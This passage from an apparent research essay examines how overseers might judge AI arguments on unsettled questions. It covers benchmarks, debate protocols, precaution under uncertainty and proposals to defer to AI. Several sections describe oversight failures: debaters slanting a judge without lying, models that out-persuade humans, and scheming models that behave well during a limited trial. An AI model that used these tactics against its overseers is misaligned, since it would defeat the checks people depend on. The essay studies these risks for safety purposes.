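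The overseer can therefore judge the reasoning now and leave the conclusion open, without waiting for the dispute to be resolved or paying anyone to forecast the outcome. This would help most with conceptual claims, which, as Carlsmith noted, people can't check by experiment or mathematics.

### Rating objections

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025) argues that people can agree more easily on the quality of a philosophical argument than on the answer to the question it addresses. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected short texts that each defend a position, gathered objections to them, and rated every objection from 0 to 1 on several scales. Centrality is how much the point under attack matters to the position, and strength is how well the attack succeeds. Other scales cover correctness, clarity and irrelevant material, and one gives an overall rating.

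One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, since it implies that her moral beliefs are true. Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. They gave 0, 0 and 0.05 to the objection that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is mistaken because that premise only reports what she believes. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken objection 0.9. Nobody had to decide whether there are moral facts to see which objection is better.

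Four to six raters scored the same 52 objections separately, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. On a measure where 0 is perfect agreement, their first ratings were between 0.08 and 0.13 away from the group's final average, while GPT-5's, the best model's at the time, were 0.17 away. This comparison slightly favours the humans because each rater's own opinion was part of the average. Most large disagreements came from reading a text differently, and discussion resolved all but three. In at least one case, raters who disagreed about an objection's conclusion still agreed closely on its strength.

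That is encouraging, but the raters were a small group of colleagues, and Cooper et al. accept that other raters might have disagreed more. They also found that ratings depended on intuition when an argument consisted mainly of an imagined example, as many philosophical arguments do.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The same project, now at Redwood Research and working with Anthropic, has since produced a larger test. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three benchmarks into one score, where 0 is random guessing:

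| Benchmark | What the model does | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates objections to a position | 560 positions, 1,461 objections | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities or preferences that should be consistent | 567 tests | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers questions in decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | 100 |

The LMCA score, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains, is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Even an ideal judge would reach only about 85, because human ratings are noisy. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore

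0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On 10 August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expected models to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

A high LMCA score mostly means agreement with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. At most 679 of the 2,140 ratings are second opinions, so more than half of the objections were rated by only one person. If Cooper tends to undervalue some kind of argument, a model will gain points by undervaluing it too. The 2025 paper also warned that a model could do fairly well just by recognising who wrote each objection, because those written by models were mostly weak, while the long ones the team had written were almost always strong.

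The decision-theory questions have right answers, even though they concern situations where philosophers disagree about what to do. In Newcomb's problem, for example, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Anyone can work out what a given theory recommends here. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then by this theory taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth $11,000. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 scored questions correctly, where guessing would give 40%. Epoch AI notes that another 130 questions, which are not scored, ask for the model's own view in such disputes.

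### A consistency test

The ACCoRD tests can be run without a right answer or an expert's opinion. Let *A* be the claim that a training method will keep a model's successors honest, and *B* the claim that experts will agree on the matter by 2036. Suppose a model gives *A* a probability of 30% and, in a separate conversation, gives 40% to *A* and *B* both being true. These two probabilities can't both be right, because *A* is true whenever *A* and *B* are both true.

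The overseer can even improve the pair of forecasts without knowing anything about the subject, by changing both to 35%. The table adds up the two forecasts' Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Outcome | 30% and 40% | 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* are both true | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| *A* is true and *B* is false | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| *A* is false | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The corrected pair scores better in every case, so the overseer can reward the correction today. An inconsistent model has made a mistake somewhere, but a consistent one may still be wrong about everything. A biologist in 1935 who was 99% sure that humans have 48 chromosomes and gave every other number a share of the remaining 1% would have been perfectly consistent, but humans have 46.

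### Choosing between research proposals

Judging one objection is a much narrower task than judging whether a line of research is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the broader skill. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The team then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

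At first, the researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, preferences they felt strongly confident about matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and confidence. It is uncertain how much discussion contributed on its own, because confident preferences had matched 59% of the time before it, and all preferences taken together matched 49% of the time afterwards. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which a conversation can fix. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about questions such as how well a technique would generalise, which people can often settle only by trying it.

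For the final benchmark, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

Even that 60% may be mostly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will typically score within about five points of 50%. If all 19 models tested had guessed independently, the best score would have been about 60% on average. Fable 5 did show some evidence of real skill, since it rose from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer and also improved in a second version of the test. But almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing would produce, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark is too small to rank the models reliably,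 but its results show no sign of the steady improvement seen on the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

One of the models' errors was that when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, they tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. When the team removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

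The comparison with humans isn't quite fair either. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had talked to each other. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

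The labels themselves limit what anyone can learn from the benchmark. Suppose each researcher matches the field's shared preference with probability *r*, independently of the others. Two of them then agree with probability

*r*² + (1 − *r*)²,

and for this to be 77%, *r* must be about 87%. A model that knew the shared preference perfectly would therefore score only about 87%. But the shared preference is still an opinion. The labels do not record which proposals led to useful results, because they reflect only what the researchers thought of them on paper. If ten American geologists had labelled proposals for research on continental drift in 1930, they would probably have agreed with each other very well, and a model trained to match them would have learned to turn down the work that eventually settled the question.

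### Debate and finding the point of difference

In these benchmarks the judge works alone. In a debate, two copies of an AI system defend opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the copy that wins. Debate is meant to make hard questions easier to judge. A wrong answer has to rest on a wrong step, the opponent gains by pointing it out, and the judge then has to check only that step.

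Researchers test whether a judge can decide correctly from arguments by using questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, because on an open dispute they couldn't tell whether the judge was right. A 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes experiments in which judges answered questions about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that they hadn't read. The debaters had read it and could show the judge verified quotations. Some judges heard instead from a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. With experienced human debaters, judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after hearing the adviser. Later experiments used language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. One of these studies also found that judges became less accurate as a single adviser became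 stronger.

Part of that contrast came from the AI judge in that study, which believed the adviser about 90% of the time. A judge that does this regardless of what the adviser says will be right only half the time. Debate still did better in a follow-up with a better-calibrated judge. Debate did not help when researchers at DeepMind had a weaker language model judge answers to questions that came without a text, such as hard science questions. The stories gave judges something to check claims against, which open disputes often lack.

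*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two systems try to resolve their disagreement instead of defending fixed positions. They list the points on which they differ, examine the evidence for each conflicting claim, and either agree on an answer or isolate the one point that divides them. The judge then decides. On difficult expert-level questions with known correct answers, weaker models acting as judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. If the judges had two answers to choose from, as is usual in debate experiments, standard debate did no better than guessing.

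Identifying exactly where two sides differ would be useful in an open dispute even if nobody could then settle it. In the argument over whether attention weights explain a model's output, it might have shown early on that the two teams wanted different things from an explanation. If two copies of one model do this work, they may share the same mistakes and agree too easily, whereas a debater has a reason to look for errors in the other's case. An overseer could reduce this risk by using systems from different developers, or by rewarding a third system for finding a mistake in whatever the first two agree on.

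### Judges who can be misled

All these methods depend on a judge who responds to good arguments more than to bad ones. Recchia and colleagues, whose participants grew more confident in wrong answers as they researched them, ran another study on the same problem. They told 192 people that a model was right most of the time and had them discuss difficult questions with it. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so participants could score 75% by accepting every answer. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not more accurate overall.

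They also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the original success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy doesn't help in an open dispute, where nobody knows the answer.

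One reply is to hide which answer the model favours, as in debates with randomly assigned sides. This should help with ordinary questions. Hiding the model's answer is harder when the question is whether the model itself is safe, because everyone can guess which answer it will give and which one its developer wants.

A debater can also mislead a judge without lying. In a debate about continental drift, one side could win honestly while selecting true facts that make Wegener's mechanism sound plausible. The judge would correctly conclude that the continents had moved, but wrongly believe that they had ploughed through the ocean floor. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove that something similar is possible in a mathematical model of debate, where one system reports a long series of probabilities and the other may challenge any of them. A challenge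 succeeds only if the reported number is far enough off. If the limit were five points, a debater could report 53% wherever the honest estimate was 50%, and still win. Each report reveals very little about any other matter, but the information the judge picks up can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent look for a persistent slant across many rounds as well as for single errors. This makes the trick harder but requires more checking, and it covers only the form of influence they studied. They proved their result for an idealised debate, so it doesn't show how often real models would use the trick or how much it would affect people.

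The most worrying evidence is about persuasion. Cooper and colleagues (2025) cite several studies of how well models persuade non-experts. One of them, by Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), has its main finding as its title, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. If a model can persuade people better than other people can, its success in convincing a judge is weaker evidence that it is right. This does not show that models could persuade people of any falsehood equally well, since a persuasive argument can also be true. But an overseer who rewards whatever convinces the judge will be training the model to persuade.

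The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the usual reply, that the opponent is just as persuasive and can expose a lie or a manipulative argument. The judge can also refuse to believe a debater who breaks agreed rules of good faith. The finding that stronger debaters made judges more accurate supports this reply, at least for stories with quotations. The reply would fail if some false claims were easier to make convincing than to refute, or if both debaters gained from the same false impression. Asking the judge to rate each argument on fixed scales, as Cooper's team did, might also make a fluent but irrelevant argument less effective. However, the Aunt Dahlia example shows that a model can carefully rate an argument on every scale and still get the ratings wrong.

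### From known answers to open questions

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from questions with known answers, and it is unclear how far skill on those questions carries over to open ones. In their 2025 study of objections, Cooper and colleagues compared ten models with and without extended reasoning, which companies train mainly on mathematics and programming. Extended reasoning reduced errors for six models, increased them for three and made no difference for one, and most of the changes were small. The researchers' best guess was that the training doesn't transfer to conceptual questions.

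In the 2026 results, models that are better in general tend to score higher on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, so some skill seems to carry over. But Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5 on the index despite doing better on many other benchmarks. Opus 5 scored highest on the index but near chance on *TASTE*, so being good at rating objections may not even make a model good at rating research proposals.

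An overseer can use past disputes to test whether well-rated arguments tend to have correct conclusions. The overseer could also start a record today by having a judge rate both sides of 1,000 open disputes, then waiting to see which side wins each one. Under the invented rates used earlier, about 39 of them would be settled within a year. If the side with the better-rated arguments won 27 of the 39, that would be unlikely to be luck, since coin tosses would do that well only about once in 80 attempts. However, the first disputes to be settled are probably the easier ones, so a good result would be weak evidence about a question that stays open for decades.

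Debate experiments could cover some of that gap by using questions with known answers and gradually making the arguments harder to check. Researchers could allow the debaters ten quotations from a story, then three, then none, and measure how quickly the judges' accuracy falls. If accuracy fell to chance while judges could still check more than they can in a typical open dispute, there would be little reason to trust debate in such disputes.

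Researchers could test judges on open questions by planting errors in arguments. For example, a researcher could take a sound argument about whether philosophical zombies are possible, change one step so that it no longer follows, and ask the judge which version is better. The researcher knows the right answer even though the philosophical question isn't settled. The researcher should do this for arguments on both sides. A judge that caught 90% of the errors on one side and 60% of those on the other would probably be favouring a conclusion, and the overseer could detect this in an afternoon. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and they don't test whether a judge would notice that an important argument is missing. To test that, the researcher could delete a good objection from a summary of the dispute and see whether the judge asks for it.

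## How should people act when the verdict may come too late?

Scientists often accept a claim long after a careful individual could have. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the Earth. Climate scientists did not broadly agree on such warming until about eighty years later, and the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990. The delay comes partly from scientists setting aside arguments that may be right but that others cannot check, much as a court ignores rumours about a defendant even if they make guilt a little more likely.

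These rules could be too slow for AI. In 2025 METR ran a trial that randomly allowed or forbade software developers to use AI tools, and found that the tools made them slightly slower. When researchers tried to test tools from later that year, the same design no longer worked, because developers left the study or changed what they worked on to avoid working without AI.

There is still a good case for the rules. People start from different beliefs and can't easily verify one another's honesty, but they can check whether someone recorded a prediction in advance or whether an experiment gives the same result twice. Evidence that passes such checks can persuade people who began on opposite sides. If governments acted on any argument that sounded convincing, they might ban vaccines before they regulated AI sensibly. Arrhenius's forecast was also less accurate than it seems in hindsight. He estimated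 that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 5 to 6 °C of warming, about twice today's best estimate, and he expected the change to take thousands of years.

Agreement about AI may also come faster than agreement about the climate did, because AI researchers can run the same experiment on many copies of a model, while climate scientists have only one Earth to observe. Better AI could speed up the research too.

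### Acting early on the ozone layer

Governments have sometimes acted before the science was settled. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the process leaves it unchanged.

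The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4%. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted.

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, winds or solar activity had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their reasoning. Benedick (2005), who had led the American delegation, told senators that the treaty imposed real short-term costs to prevent "speculative future dangers".

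Two weeks after the signing, a team that had flown instruments into the hole reported that ozone fell sharply where a chlorine compound rose, which pointed strongly to CFCs as the cause. In 1988 a scientific panel found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. An assessment in 1989 concluded that halving CFCs was not enough, and governments agreed to phase them out completely. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), reports that the maximum ozone deficit in the 2025 Antarctic hole was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, though any one year's hole depends partly on the weather.

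Two things made early action on CFCs easier. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* points out that governments could adjust the treaty as evidence came in, so the first version did not have to be right. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had also identified a leading substitute by 1976, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model.

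Early action can also go wrong. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergies should not eat peanuts before age three, because limited research had suggested that early exposure caused allergies. It withdrew the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. In 2015 a British trial of 640 high-risk infants found that early exposure protected them. By age five, 17.2% of those who had avoided peanuts were allergic, compared with 3.2% of those who had eaten them regularly. The advice had probably caused some of the allergies it was meant to prevent.

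A mistaken precaution can also stay in place after the evidence no longer supports it. The United States banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969. American reviews in the mid-1980s concluded that it probably does not cause cancer by itself, but the country has never lifted the ban.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose that releasing an AI system now carries a 20% chance of a loss of 100, and that each year of waiting costs 5 in lost benefits. Releasing it now costs 20 on average, so waiting for the answer is cheaper only if it comes within

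20 / 5 = 4 years.

At the invented rates used earlier, 6% of open disputes end each year, so the average wait is nearly 17 years and the average loss from waiting is about 83. A third of the disputes end because people abandon the question. If the developer releases the system anyway when that happens, the average total loss rises to 90.

Waiting for only a year or two doesn't help either. Each year of waiting loses 5 and has a roughly 4% chance of producing a verdict that would save 20 on average, for an expected saving of only 0.8. Waiting would be worthwhile if the chance of a verdict were above 25% a year, or if the possible loss were above 625 instead of 100. A possible loss of 100 is clearly too low for a mistake that could kill billions of people.

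The calculation also depends on the answer to the disputed question. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Using that figure instead of 20% cuts the longest worthwhile wait from four years to about nine days.

A smaller step that the developer can reverse may be better than either choice. Suppose it releases the system to a few customers for a year, in a form it can withdraw. This gives up benefits worth 3 and, if the system is dangerous, causes a tenth of the full loss, which adds 2 on average. If the trial would expose a dangerous system with probability *d*, and the developer releases the system fully when nothing goes wrong, the average cost is

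3 + 2 + 20(1 − *d*).

| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Release now | 20 |
| Wait for the dispute to end | 90 |
| Limited release that would expose 75% of dangerous systems | 10 |
| Limited release that would expose none | 25 |

The trial is worth running only if it would expose a dangerous system at least a quarter of the time. It could easily do so for ordinary faults, but a scheming model might behave well until the full release, and running the trial would then be worse than skipping it. The calculation also assumes that the developer can withdraw the system, but the developer can't take back a model's weights once someone has downloaded them.

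### Precautions while a dispute is open

The easiest precaution is to write down in advance what would settle a claim. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, does this for predictions by AI Snake Oil, a newsletter that is sceptical of many claims about AI. One question is whether, by the end of 2026, an AI can tell from video whether a chess player has broken the rule that you must move a piece you touch. The answer can be yes only if people have had ample opportunity to search for real games that the system misjudges. Khoja also gives a 60% chance that an AI will forecast better than leading forecasting platforms, which the newsletter had expected to take at least a decade.

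Writing such rules takes a few hours, plus the time the two sides need to agree on them. But even the chess question depends on evaluators or the public agreeing that the system is reliable enough. For a claim about honesty, the two sides may be unable to name any observation both would accept.

A dated public record would make it harder to forget or reword old claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something similar for AI developers. Outside evaluators would work inside a company, try to verify or refute its safety claims, and publish the results. The same format could also cover claims made by the AI systems themselves.

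This requires skilled people and access to confidential work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, partly to examine whether training encourages models to subvert the alignment of their successors. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, possibly by enough to prevent a definite finding. A record of what evaluators could not check is still useful, but readers could easily conclude that there was no problem because none was found.

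People can also rely first on the claims they can check soon. This is roughly Carlsmith's plan, which would automate experimental safety research before work that is mostly argument. But the harder questions then have to wait, including whether the experiments add up to a case for deploying a system. Early successes on easy claims may also make people too confident about the hard ones.

Limiting how much people build on unchecked claims would contain the damage from a mistake. If each step is independently 90% likely to be right, three steps will all be right 73% of the time, but ten steps only 35% of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a similar legal limit, "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors. Developers would give up some speed, and the limit would do little to slow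 competitors in countries without one. It could also fail because nobody knows which results depend on which claims, especially once AI agents write most of the code.

The most demanding precaution is to slow AI development as a whole. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. He proposes outside evaluators working within each company, then limits coordinated among companies in democracies, and finally an international agreement. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

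At the invented rates, two extra years would settle fewer than 8% of open disputes. The case for slowing down therefore depends on what researchers could learn from experiments in that time, and is much weaker if they would only be waiting for experts to agree. Amodei's argument is about experiments, so the low settlement rate doesn't weaken it.

The political objections are harder to answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company currently winning. There is also no accepted speed for AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, discusses Boaz Barak's plan for keeping AI under human control with the help of other AI systems. The plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz reports that Barak does not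 know a good way to set or enforce one.

### Letting AI systems decide

If human experts can't settle a question in time, AI systems could make the judgement instead. AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

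Leaders of rival companies disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is still a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

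The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker than it looks, because accident statistics show within a few years how safely the cars drive. People can wait for that evidence before letting the cars drive them. No such statistics exist for the judgement that a future model will be honest. A person can therefore favour self-driving cars and still oppose letting an AI decide whether to deploy its successor.

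Opposing a handover does not by itself provide another way to make these decisions. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, reports a lecture in which Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, said that many people in the industry expect AI to take control because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable". He urged the audience to reject that view. Mowshowitz also dislikes a handover, but thinks every alternative proposed so far is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

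Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research sets out conditions for deferring to AI systems more safely. Developers should defer only to systems slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety work, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. The systems must accept correction and shutdown, and people should keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. People can also defer only in part. If the AIs are good at research but poor at strategy, for example, people can keep making the strategic choices until later systems improve.

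Greenblatt also suggests how to test for good behaviour on work that nobody can check. Researchers could train models with weaker oversight than they have available, then use their best oversight to see how the models behave on harder tasks. If behaviour gets much worse as the training oversight gets weaker, it will probably also be bad on tasks that nobody can oversee. Safety groups' unpublished research could provide another test, since a model can't have memorised it.

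Greenblatt mostly rejects the common objection that safety researchers disagree too much for anyone to know what good judgement would look like. Greenblatt argues that poorer judgement, if still within the range of thoughtful experts, might make the work perhaps five times slower without ruining it. Human researchers would also have the same disagreements, and AI systems could pursue several experts' approaches at once. The point about human researchers is fair. But a wrong judgement about whether to deploy a system could do far more harm than a delay, and pursuing several approaches gives less protection if copies of one model carry them all out.

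Greenblatt tentatively gives the AIs more than a 90% chance of managing the risks if they have a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers. Greenblatt also calls deferring to them in a rush hugely risky and would much prefer more time. The estimate depends on the AIs not scheming, a problem Greenblatt mostly assumes developers have handled separately. Anyone relying on these conditions would first have to judge whether the AIs were honest, and that dispute is among the least likely to end in time.
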